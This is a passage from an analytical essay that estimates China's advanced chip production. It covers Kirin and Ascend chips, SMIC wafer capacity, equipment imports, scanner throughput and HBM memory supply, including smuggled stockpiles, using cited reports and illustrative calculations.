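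Date codes show how long production has lasted but not its rate. A line packaging 1,000 chips a week and one packaging a million would both leave codes spread across the year. Repeat purchases help a little, since a laboratory that can buy the same model from ordinary shops every three months knows that supply has continued. But the rate has to come from sales data, a company's statement or some kind of count.

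Serial numbers could supply the count. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. The method assumes that the numbers run from 1 to an unknown total *N* without gaps, and that the sample is random. If an analyst has *k* samples and the highest number among them is *m*, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = m + \frac{m}{k} - 1$$

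The *k* sampled numbers leave *m* − *k* unseen numbers below the highest, *m*, spread over *k* gaps, so the average gap is *m*/*k* − 1. The unseen numbers above *m* should on average fill one more gap of the same size. If the highest of four serial numbers is 60, the average gap is 14 and the estimate is 74.

With only four samples, the estimate is rough. The true total must be at least 60, and the usual 95% bound puts it at no more than about 125, because with a larger total the chance of drawing four numbers all at or below 60 would be under 5%. But that range, about a factor of two, is much narrower than analysts can achieve for many quantities in chip production.

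A suitable number is hard to find. Thousands of packages may share the same marking, which usually consists of a part name, a date code and a lot code. Lots normally contain 25 wafers. If SMIC numbered the lots of one Kirin model in order from 1, an estimate of 74 lots would mean 1,850 wafers, or about 580,000 good dies at a 70% yield. But a foundry can number lots across all its customers, skip numbers or scramble them, and an outsider can't tell which it has done. Chipmakers often also store a unique identity in each die, but only they know how to decode it.

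A phone's IMEI, the number that identifies it to mobile networks, is more promising. It contains a six-digit serial number within a block of up to a million that the industry body GSMA assigns to a particular model. An analyst who collected IMEIs from many Kirin phones could estimate how many numbers Huawei had used in each block. Accelerators don't connect to mobile networks, so they have no public equivalent, and outsiders can't read the labels on boards in data centres.

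### The stacked Kirin 9050

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro on 7 September 2026 in a tri-fold phone, the Mate XT 2. The next day, Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026) described the chip as mass-produced. LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting one chip's logic between two dies and bonding them face to face, which shortens the wires between them.

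The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open, and Bùi reported the result within a month of the launch in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The upper die does most of the computing and appears to be made on N+3. The lower die holds the cache and the input and output circuits and appears to be made on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the nodes. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals through the lower die, and the clearance around them takes up about 8% of its usable area.

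Huawei claims that density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per mm², according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). The 155 million figure is 37% above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for N+3, so Huawei must be using a different measure. Ahmad and Wagner also note that Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. This makes the process look denser than it is and obscures the fact that every chip now uses two dies, which matters for production.

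Stacking dies could greatly reduce the number of chips made per wafer. Huawei's copper contacts are 1.5 micrometres apart, and at that spacing factories usually bond whole wafers before cutting them, because placing single dies so accurately is difficult. A good die can then end up attached to a bad one. If both dies were 140 mm² and 70% of each worked, 49% of the stacks would work, and two wafers would supply about 220 chips, or 110 per wafer. A flat chip of the same size would give 315 per wafer. If Huawei could test the dies first and bond only good ones, it would get about 157 chips per wafer, half as many as with the flat chip. The real dies may be smaller, and the bonding itself will spoil some stacks.

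So far the outside evidence suggests that the Kirin 9050 is at the first-product stage or early in the ramp. By early October it was in the Mate XT 2 and the Mate 90 Pro Max, both expensive phones. Xu said the team had not known at first whether it could mass-produce the chip with a high yield, and that results had since met or exceeded expectations, but did not give a yield or production volume. Asked about cheaper phones, Xu said it would depend on what future products needed, according to 第一财经, Yicai's Chinese-language service. If the 9050 series reaches the nova line in 2027, that would be much better evidence of volume than the word "mass-produced" at the launch.

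Epoch AI does not expect the first Ascend with LogicFolding until 2030, four years after the phone. Yield may explain part of the delay. The Poisson model gives a 35% yield for a 400 mm² die, so blind bonding would leave about 12% of stacks working. Two wafers would then produce 18 working stacks, whereas a single wafer now produces 50 working flat dies. Accelerators also use far more power than phones, and heat is harder to remove from stacked logic. Even a very successful Kirin 9050 would therefore not be a good reason to expect stacked Ascends much sooner.

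### China's EUV prototype

A chipmaking machine can also work long before it is useful in a factory. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the light but had not yet produced working chips. The laboratory would still have to print accurate patterns, align them over many layers, and keep the machine running for most of the day, fast enough to be economical. Someone would then have to build dozens of copies, each with mirrors and light sources that few suppliers can make.

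The Dutch company ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, delivered its first research models in 2006, and phones with EUV-made processors went on sale in 2019. China may move faster because it knows the method works and can hire people who have built the machines. Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines will probably not be available until after 2030.

A teardown could provide an early hint of EUV use if it found a SMIC die with wires about 32 nm apart whose widths did not show the repeating errors of quadruple patterning. Those wires would probably have been printed with EUV. One such chip would prove little about volume, especially if it came from a cryptocurrency miner. It is also unclear whether Huawei plans to use EUV. Its density roadmap jumps from 215 million transistors per mm² in 2030 to 295 million in 2031, which Ahmad and Wagner think could mean a third layer of logic, some use of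 EUV, or a further push with DUV.

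## Wafer capacity, and what equipment imports say about it

Most of China's DUV lithography scanners come from abroad, as do most of the etching, coating and inspection machines used with them. Customs offices and foreign suppliers therefore have records of this equipment even when the buyer publishes nothing. Analysts use these records to estimate how many wafers China can process each month. The best-known estimates of its capacity at 7 nm and below differ by more than a factor of two.

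### Customs data, suppliers' revenue and construction sites

China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) by Silverado, a Washington think tank. Lithography was the largest category. Some analysts follow the figures monthly, by country and type of machine. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) found that South Korea's lithography imports in April 2026 were 286% higher than a year earlier, while China's equipment imports were comparatively weak. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found China's imports concentrating in Shanghai, Beijing and Guangdong, the province where several chipmakers linked to Huawei are building factories.

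The totals depend on what an analyst counts. Customs heading 8486, which covers chipmaking machines, also includes equipment for flat-panel displays and spare parts. Silverado attributes 9% of China's 2025 imports, or about $4.6 billion, to the United States, while Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* puts direct American shipments at about $2 billion. Yole Group, a market research firm, estimates China's whole equipment market in 2025 at $46.7 billion, which is less than Silverado's figure for imports alone.

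Customs data also record where a machine came from, which may not be where its maker is based. By Nikkei Asia's count, the three largest American toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years, more than nine times the value of direct shipments from the United States. Many of their machines now come from factories in Singapore and Malaysia. But China's equipment imports from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia totaled only about $11 billion. The remaining revenue may include machines from other countries, maintenance contracts and sales in months outside the calendar year.

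Toolmakers' accounts avoid the problem of origin. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, uses figures obtained from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. It reports that the five companies' revenue from China was $38 billion in 2024, 39% of their worldwide total. That is 77% of the 2024 imports implied by Silverado's figures. The five companies supply an estimated 80% to 85% of the world market, so the two kinds of record roughly agree. Both include equipment for foreign-owned plants in China, such as the memory factories of Samsung and SK Hynix.

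A supplier's China share is harder to interpret than its China revenue, because it also depends on sales elsewhere. In 2024 China bought 59% of ASML's lithography machines but provided only 36% of its revenue, since ASML's expensive EUV machines went to other countries. The same problem affects Besi, a Dutch maker of advanced packaging machines that analysts watch for signs of AI chip production. A rise in Besi's China share could mean more Ascend chips, more packaging of other chips, or fewer orders from Taiwan. It would not indicate wafer capacity in any case, because Besi's machines handle finished dies.

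Satellite and street-level photographs can show when a factory's shell, power supply and cleanroom (the dust-free hall where the machines stand) are being built. They give a rough upper limit on how much equipment will fit and an earliest date for production. But a cleanroom of a given size can process fewer wafers a month on a 7 nm process than on a 28 nm one, because each wafer needs more steps, and these photographs don't show which process the owner has installed.

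### From scanners to wafers

To turn machines into wafers, analysts look for the type of machine that limits a factory's output. Lithography is a natural choice because ASML has about 83% of the market and China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine when the House committee reported. The scanners that matter for 7 nm are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. If a factory has *n* of them, each exposing *R* wafers an hour for *H* productive hours a month, and every finished wafer needs *E* immersion exposures, monthly capacity is

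$$W = \frac{n \times R \times H}{E}$$

Multi-patterning raises *E*. A 28 nm process prints most of its fine layers in one exposure each. For the tightest layers at 7 nm, the factory has to multiply printed ridges into finer lines, as SMIC does on N+3, and then cut the lines wherever a wire should end. The cuts can take two or three more exposures.

ASML advertises about 275 wafers an hour for the NXT:1980Di, the kind of immersion scanner China can still buy. The table uses illustrative values for the other inputs because factories do not publish them, and it assumes 730 hours in a month.

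| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed per hour | 150 | 250 | 275 |
| Share of hours spent exposing wafers | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Immersion exposures per 7 nm wafer | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| 7 nm wafers a month from one scanner | 1,460 | 3,910 | 6,090 |
| Scanners needed for 20,000 wafers a month | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Scanners needed for 45,000 wafers a month | 31 | 12 | 8 |

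A 28 nm wafer plausibly needs eight exposures, so with the middle inputs one scanner could print 17,100 wafers a month. Moving the scanner to 7 nm work therefore cuts its output by more than three-quarters. The 7 nm estimate varies by a factor of four between the pessimistic and optimistic columns, even though no single input varies by more than a factor of two.

The bigger difficulty is that 7 nm production needs so few scanners. ASML sold about 130 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and 70% of them went to China, according to the House committee, up from 26% in 2022. At the middle rate, those roughly 90 machines could print 350,000 7 nm wafers a month, and even at the pessimistic rate they could print 130,000. China clearly has far less advanced capacity than that, so most of the scanners must be printing older chips or memory, waiting for installation, or running well below their potential.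 The number of scanners China has bought is therefore consistent with every published estimate of its 7 nm capacity.

The formula also leaves out the other machines. Most of the extra work in multi-patterning is depositing and etching films, so a factory with enough scanners could still be short of etchers. An analyst who counted only scanners would overestimate its capacity.

### The same machines for old and new chips

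In late 2023 the Dutch government stopped ASML from exporting its three best immersion models to China. Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. American rules restricted sales of the older model only to a short list of advanced factories, such as SMIC's plant with the 7 nm lines. Other Chinese buyers could order it freely, officially for 28 nm and older processes.

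Silverado treats the record imports as evidence that China is expanding its production of mature chips, and worries about overcapacity. The House committee says that SMIC and others can use the same scanners to make large volumes of 7 nm chips, though so far apparently with poor efficiency and yield. Both could be right, because a factory can buy a scanner for 28 nm work and use it for 7 nm later. A 7 nm line needs few scanners, so most of the imports probably do serve mature chips and memory. But for the same reason, diverting a small share would be enough to greatly increase China's advanced capacity without noticeably changing the import total.

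Licence records do not resolve this either. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker asked the American government for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates, and received 110. The records the committee saw did not specify the items, although the committee thought they were very unlikely to be for advanced production.

### Stockpiles and substitute buyers

Chinese companies have good reason to buy machines before they need them. Patel and colleagues explain that the US government usually signals new controls in advance, and that Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers can rush orders for years' worth of equipment. In April 2026, American lawmakers introduced another bill to tighten the rules, the MATCH Act, giving Chinese companies a new reason to buy early.

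A surge in imports may therefore reflect when buyers expected new controls, and the wafers may follow years later or never. ASML considered its recent sales to China abnormally high and expected the country to provide only about 20% of its revenue in 2026, down from 29% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Chinese capacity could still rise as imports fall if factories spend 2026 installing machines from storage. But SMIC warned in February 2026 that equipment it had already acquired might not become full production capacity that year, as Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand* reported.

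Tracking equipment sales only to companies already under American restrictions can also hide growth in sales to China's most sensitive factories. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's revenue from Chinese companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its revenue from all the companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP suggests that newer companies were stepping in for the restricted ones, and does not accuse Lam of breaking any law.

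### Huawei's own factories

Many of the newer buyers have links to Huawei. The committee names Pengxinwei, which Washington restricted in 2022, and SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which it did not restrict until December 2024. A Shenzhen government agency owns three of the four, along with SiCarrier, a toolmaker that works closely with Huawei. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates the factories built for it. They estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than the year before, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SemiAnalysis first published that figure in autumn 2024, so it was partly a forecast.

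If the equipment for an advanced logic line costs $200,000 per wafer of monthly capacity (an illustrative figure), $7.3 billion would buy enough for about 36,000 wafers a month. But SwaySure makes memory, and Patel and colleagues say that Huawei also buys foreign machines to take apart and copy. If a third of the money went to memory and a tenth to copying, the rest would buy enough for only about 21,000 logic wafers a month. The total also depends on which companies an analyst counts as Huawei's, because Huawei does not appear in the ownership records.

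Press reports describe the factories in more detail but rarely give wafer numbers. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would begin production by the end of the year and two more would follow in 2026. According to a summary by TrendForce (2025), the three could surpass the current output of comparable lines at SMIC once fully ramped. Patel and colleagues, apparently referring to the same reporting, wrote that the factories' combined production could exceed SMIC's "by next year", which is a much stronger claim because the summary gives no date for the full ramp. The comparison also can't be converted into a wafer count, because nobody outside SMIC knows the output of the comparable lines.

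By February 2026 some of these companies still seemed to be at an early stage. Pengxinwei had become a base for Huawei's research and pilot production, and a company in Dongguan was aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nm, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which summarises Nikkei's reporting. A pilot line may have the same scanners as a volume factory but process only a small fraction as many wafers.

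### Idle machines and missing parts

An installed scanner adds to capacity only while it runs. American rules bar American citizens and companies from servicing machines at restricted advanced factories without a licence. ASML applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China, and none of the applications that the House committee reviewed had been approved. ASML can still send most goods from the Netherlands, so its Chinese customers have not lost all support. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers were taking consumable parts from one machine to repair others. A factory doing this might own ten machines and run eight, but customs data would still show ten. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) lists shortages of parts and service among the company's risks but does not say whether any machines have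 stopped.

Slow production also delays the output from new capacity, though it does not lower the monthly output of a factory running at a steady rate. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts on a new line in December 2026 would become an accelerator around August 2027, so capacity at the end of a year is a poor guide to how many accelerators were finished that year.

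### Domestic machines

Import data exclude the machines China makes for itself. AMEC, a Shanghai company, had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines worldwide by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). A chamber is the sealed compartment where etching or deposition takes place, and one machine may have several. AMEC's revenue grew more than fivefold between 2020 and 2025, according to Nikkei Asia. The committee's report put Chinese suppliers' share of their home market at 14% in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, and Tom's Hardware reports that the share has since passed 30%.

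Imports understate the growth in China's equipment purchases when domestic suppliers' share is rising. If Chinese suppliers' share went from 20% to 30% in a year while imports rose by 4%, total purchases would have risen by 19%. These shares are illustrative, since the published ones come from different sources and may be defined differently.

Import data leave out Chinese-made tools, but this matters least for lithography, where Chinese factories still rely on foreign machines. SMIC has reportedly been testing a prototype DUV scanner from a SiCarrier subsidiary. If that machine reaches volume production, counts of imported scanners will no longer reliably show how many scanners China's factories own.

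### What SMIC's accounts allow

SMIC's latest interim results still give no breakdown of revenue by node. None of the seven research projects listed there is for a node finer than 28 nm, although SMIC has been making the Kirin 9030 on N+3 since 2025. The list is evidently incomplete, so an analyst can't use it to judge what SMIC is working on.

Company-wide totals can still rule out some claims. SMIC's monthly capacity reached 1.06 million 8-inch equivalents at the end of 2025, up 3.5% in one quarter, according to Newswav. By the end of June 2026 it was 1.097 million, according to AnySilicon's *SMIC Q2 2026 Revenue Surpasses $3 Billion*. In 12-inch terms, SMIC added about 16,000 wafers a month across all nodes in the last quarter of 2025, and about the same in the first half of 2026. Patel and colleagues expected the advanced lines to grow by 15,000 wafers a month over the whole of 2026.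 The total increase is large enough to include that growth, but it would be the same if all the new capacity were at 28 nm.

Capital spending doesn't show how much of the new capacity is advanced either. SMIC spent $3.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $207,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity it added. A high figure can be a sign of advanced capacity, because advanced lines cost more per wafer than mature ones. But the money also paid for buildings and for machines that SMIC may not install until later, and earlier budgets paid for some of the capacity that opened in those months.

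Revenue is a better test. In the second quarter of 2026, 12-inch wafers provided 78.2% of SMIC's wafer revenue, or about $740 million a month. If an advanced wafer sells for $10,000 (an illustrative price), 45,000 of them a month would bring in $450 million, or 61% of all 12-inch revenue. That would leave $290 million for all of SMIC's other 12-inch wafers, including its large 28 nm business. At the same price, 20,000 advanced wafers a month would account for 27%. This favours the lower estimate, but the result depends on the price. At $6,000 a wafer, 45,000 wafers would account for a more believable 37%.

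Phone chips provide a second check. Smartphones accounted for 16.9% of wafer revenue in that quarter, about $160 million a month. At $10,000 a wafer, that would pay for at most 16,000 advanced wafers a month, and fewer because phones also contain many cheap chips. Huawei's 100 million Kirin devices imply about 8,500 wafers a month at a 70% yield, which is within that limit. The same check does not work for Ascends because SMIC does not disclose which category includes accelerators.

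Growth in SMIC's total revenue is weak evidence about its AI chip production. The company credited its record third quarter of 2026 largely to faster-growing demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, as Ma reported in Global Times. AI data centres need many of these chips, but SMIC can make most of them on mature processes.

Even the capacity figure is partly a matter of judgement. According to Channel Insider, SMIC's management has said that utilisation generally peaks at around 95% because research and product testing use the rest. Yet SMIC reported 97.3% for the third quarter of 2026. Its factories probably processed more wafers than their rated capacity, or set aside less capacity for research than usual.

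### Why the capacity estimates disagree

The published estimates cover different companies, processes and dates.

| Source | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei's sources, reported by TrendForce, February 2026 | China's output at the 7 nm and perhaps 5 nm level | Fewer than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |
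| Tom's Hardware, 2026 | Combined capacity at 22 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |

TrendForce's summary of the Nikkei report gives no unit of time for "fewer than 20,000" wafers, but the figure can't be annual. Making a hundred million Kirin chips a year would take at least 72,000 wafers even if every die worked. Other details changed as the report was retold. TrendForce describes a national goal of 100,000 wafers and a more ambitious one of "adding another 500,000" by 2030, while Tom's Hardware presents both as SMIC's goals and gives half a million as the total.

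Some of the gap between 45,000 and 20,000 comes from comparing capacity with output. Suppose SMIC's advanced capacity rose steadily from 25,000 at the end of 2024 (an illustrative figure) to 45,000 a year later. Wafers that took eight months to finish and came out in February 2026 would have started in June 2025, when capacity was about 35,000. At 95% utilisation, output would be about 33,000. The difference between capacity and output could therefore account for roughly half of the gap, under assumptions that favour reconciling the two figures.

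The other half looks like real disagreement, and the difference in coverage makes it worse, because Nikkei's sources were describing the whole country, including Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked factories, so their number should be higher than one for SMIC alone. But Tom's Hardware or SemiAnalysis may have drawn the boundary between nodes in the wrong place. The Tom's Hardware range for 22 nm and below in 2025 includes SMIC's older 14 nm lines, yet Patel and colleagues' SemiAnalysis figure of 45,000 for 7 nm and below falls inside it. If SemiAnalysis counted some 14 nm lines that SMIC could convert, its number would measure potential 7 nm capacity, while Nikkei's would measure what China was actually making.

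The estimates for future capacity are much closer. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, and the national target is 100,000 by early 2027 or early 2028. Reaching that target from 20,000 would require adding 80,000 wafers a month of capacity. SMIC has recently been adding about 43,000 a month each year across all nodes, so the target would take up nearly two years of its entire expansion unless Hua Hong and Huawei's factories contributed a large share. Scanners probably wouldn't prevent this, since the middle column of the table implies that only about 20 more would be needed. Yield, parts and the other machines are more likely obstacles.

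The disagreement affects how many Ascend dies Huawei could plausibly make. Patel and colleagues' baseline gives Ascends up to 20,000 SMIC wafers a month, which is China's entire output by the Nikkei figure. The "millions" of dies they expect from those wafers must be an annual figure, since 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million candidate dies. An annual figure also fits their other claims, such as that SMIC's whole advanced capacity could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year, since 45,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield would make 17 million.

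Huawei's actual plans need far fewer wafers. Tom's Hardware reports a target of about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs for 2026. At a 35% die yield, or 25 accelerators per wafer, that would take about 2,500 wafers a month. At half that yield, it would take 5,000. Adding 8,500 for Kirins gives a total of 11,000 to 13,500 wafers a month, which is within even the lowest capacity estimate.

The dispute matters more for Huawei's competitors. In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. If SMIC could make 45,000 advanced wafers a month, Huawei's plans would leave more than 30,000 for everyone else, enough for several million large dies a year even at a poor yield. If it could make fewer than 20,000, the other designers would share well under 10,000. A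 shortage is easier to explain at the lower figure, although demand for AI chips in China may be high enough to exhaust either.

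## Finished accelerators, and the limit set by memory and packaging

Huawei can't finish an accelerator without memory to put beside the logic dies, however many wafers SMIC can process. Patel and colleagues expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Huawei's production in 2025. Under such a shortage, doubling SMIC's yield would have added to Huawei's stock of dies without increasing the number of accelerators it could sell.

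An estimate built from wafers, allocation and logic yield therefore gives only an upper limit. When memory is the scarce input, the earlier formula reduces to

finished accelerators = memory stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per package

This formula includes packaging yield but not logic yield. A failed package usually ruins the functioning memory stacks inside it, and the factory has no spare stacks to replace them. Raising packaging yield from 80% to 90% would give Huawei 12.5% more accelerators from the same number of stacks.

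### The stockpile of foreign memory

Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million HBM stacks, according to Patel and colleagues. Seven million of them arrived between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced controls on advanced HBM, and 31 December, when suppliers had to comply in full. Other makers and routes bring the total to about 13 million. That is enough for the 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs mentioned earlier if every package works, or for 1.3 million if 80% do.

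A separate Epoch AI dataset offers a rough check. It estimates the world's HBM supply at $7.5 billion for the last quarter of 2024, by dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. Epoch AI attributes most of that to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which leaves about 38%, or roughly $2.9 billion. At the usual $10 to $20 per gigabyte, seven million 16 GB stacks would have cost between $1.1 billion and $2.2 billion, so the remainder is large enough to include them. But it also includes unused supply, purchases by other chip designers and modelling errors, so it supports the account of a rush without confirming the number of stacks.

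The amount of memory left for 2026 is harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, which gives 166 million GB. It then subtracts the memory used for the 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (64 GB each) and 610,000 910Cs (128 GB each) that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. At an 80% packaging yield, making these chips used 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would supply 280,000 more 910Cs.

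This is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either one change it a lot. With 10% fewer stacks at the start, Huawei could make only 176,000 more 910Cs. It could make 150,000 at a 70% packaging yield and 410,000 at 90%. The result also depends on the estimate of past production. Epoch AI reports that the brokerage Bernstein put 2025 output at 350,000 of each model, which is far fewer 910Cs than Epoch AI itself estimates. If Bernstein is right, Huawei used less memory in 2025 and could make about 455,000 910Cs from what was left.

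It is also unclear when Huawei began to use the 13 million stacks. Patel and colleagues describe them as memory that China "has procured", which could include stacks used in 910Bs earlier in 2024. If another 300,000 910Bs used stacks from the same total, the remainder would fall to 130,000 910Cs.

### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI estimates smuggling from the monthly revenue reports of CoAsia and Faraday, which it describes as Samsung distributors. Analysts suspect that sharp increases in this revenue came from selling restricted HBM to Chinese buyers. Epoch AI counts revenue above a normal baseline as smuggling, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. That is enough for 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. At an 80% packaging yield, these chip counts imply about $450 million of suspicious revenue for 2025 and $180 million for 2026.

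The price could easily be wrong. Chinese buyers pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market, according to the Reuters sources cited in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, enough for about 27,000 accelerators instead of 80,000. Some of the extra revenue may also have come from legal sales.

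The method would also miss memory that arrived through anyone else. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought the two companies' revenue had returned to normal and the route through them had closed. In June 2026, however, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reported that some Chinese companies were still obtaining foreign HBM3, a newer generation than most of the stockpile. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules that the export rules still allow into China, where buyers can remove the memory and use it in Chinese accelerators. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative" and advises readers to treat it as a scenario.

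Epoch AI assumes that the memory smuggled in 2025 was HBM3 or better and that Huawei put it in 910Cs, leaving more of the older HBM2E stockpile for 2026. Teardowns can test this. The two 910C memory samples that TechInsights described in October 2025 were both HBM2E. Two samples are too few to rule out the assumption, but finding HBM3 in a 910C would support it.

### How much HBM China can make

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 but used only 5,000 a month for HBM. They infer this partly from the company's filings for its stock-market listing, in which ordinary memory accounts for about 99% of 2025 revenue. They expect HBM to take 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

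That growth depends partly on government pressure, because ordinary memory is a better business for CXMT. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and ordinary memory also earned higher margins in 2026. CXMT's listing prospectus sets out plans for 29.5 billion yuan and doesn't mention HBM.

Yield reduces the supply further. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 memory dies work and that 70% of eight-high stacks survive stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%. In late 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria 2025) cited experts who did not expect CXMT's HBM3 yield to pass 40% before the second half of 2026, partly because CXMT was reportedly adopting a method that heats and joins all the dies in a stack at once. SK Hynix and a Japanese supplier took several years to develop the filler for this method, and CXMT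 may need as long with its own supplier. Zakaria attributes this to engineering, not export controls, so CXMT's yield could improve without new foreign machines.

A rough calculation shows how these figures lead to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would produce 360,000 wafers in a full year. But it was due to reach that rate only at the end of the year, and Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become a finished accelerator. These adjustments cut the estimate to a quarter, equivalent to about 90,000 wafers.

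Suppose each memory die covers 120 mm² (an illustrative figure), so that a wafer has 528 candidates. The yields above then give

$$\frac{528 \times 0.35}{8} \times 0.70 \approx 16 \text{ good stacks per wafer}$$

CXMT would make about 1.46 million stacks. Epoch AI assigns 75% of them to Huawei, along with the whole output of XMC, a smaller company that it assumes makes a tenth as many as CXMT. That gives Huawei 1.24 million stacks, or 990,000 after packaging losses, which is enough for about 250,000 950DT accelerators at four stacks each. This matches Epoch AI's figure partly because of the assumed die size, since a 100 mm² die would give 300,000.

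Because CXMT's output is growing so quickly, the lag between starting an HBM wafer and finishing an accelerator has a large effect on how many wafers count toward a year's production. If HBM starts rise steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, CXMT starts about 86,000 wafers from January through July, early enough for accelerators finished that year if the lag is five months. If the lag is eight months, the time JP Morgan gives for a logic wafer to become a packaged Ascend, only the 37,000 wafers started by the end of April would count, plus some from 2025.

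The height of the stacks matters almost as much. Huawei lists the 950DT with 96 GB or 144 GB, and Epoch AI assumes all those made in 2026 have 96 GB, in four eight-high stacks. The 144 GB version would need four 12-high stacks. If each added layer carries the same risk of failure as a layer in the eight-high stack, 59% of the taller stacks would survive, and a wafer would supply nine of them instead of 16 eight-high stacks. Each 144 GB accelerator would then use 1.8 times as many CXMT wafers as a 96 GB one.

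### Adding up 1.5 million Ascends

Epoch AI assigns each source of memory to the chip that can use it.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpile, including the part spared by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
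| Total | | 1,500,000 |

The 430,000 consists of 280,000 910Cs from the remaining stockpile and 150,000 that smuggled memory made possible. Epoch AI doesn't assign this memory to the 950DT because the old 16 GB stacks are too small and slow for it.

Half of the total, the 750,000, is a reported shipment plan rather than a supply estimate. Epoch AI argues only that CXMT could supply enough memory for it. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* gives the target as 750,000 units of the whole 950 series, not just the 950PR. If that is correct, the table counts the 320,000 950DTs twice and the total should be 1.18 million.

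Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weak confirmation if the Journal's figure and the 750,000 target both come from Huawei's plans. The two totals may also measure different things, since Huawei has said the 950DT will be available only in the fourth quarter, and many of those made in 2026 may ship in 2027.

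Orders provide another check. According to TrendForce, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would be half of those in the table. DeepSeek could expect delivery over a longer period, but a plan that size would be hard to explain if Huawei could make only a few tens of thousands a year.

### The memory in the Ascend 950PR

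Huawei eased the memory limit by designing two accelerators, the 950DT and the 950PR, around the same logic dies. Both deliver 2 petaflops (2 quadrillion operations a second) in a low-precision format called FP4. The 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR. The older 910C has as much memory as the 950PR and twice its bandwidth.

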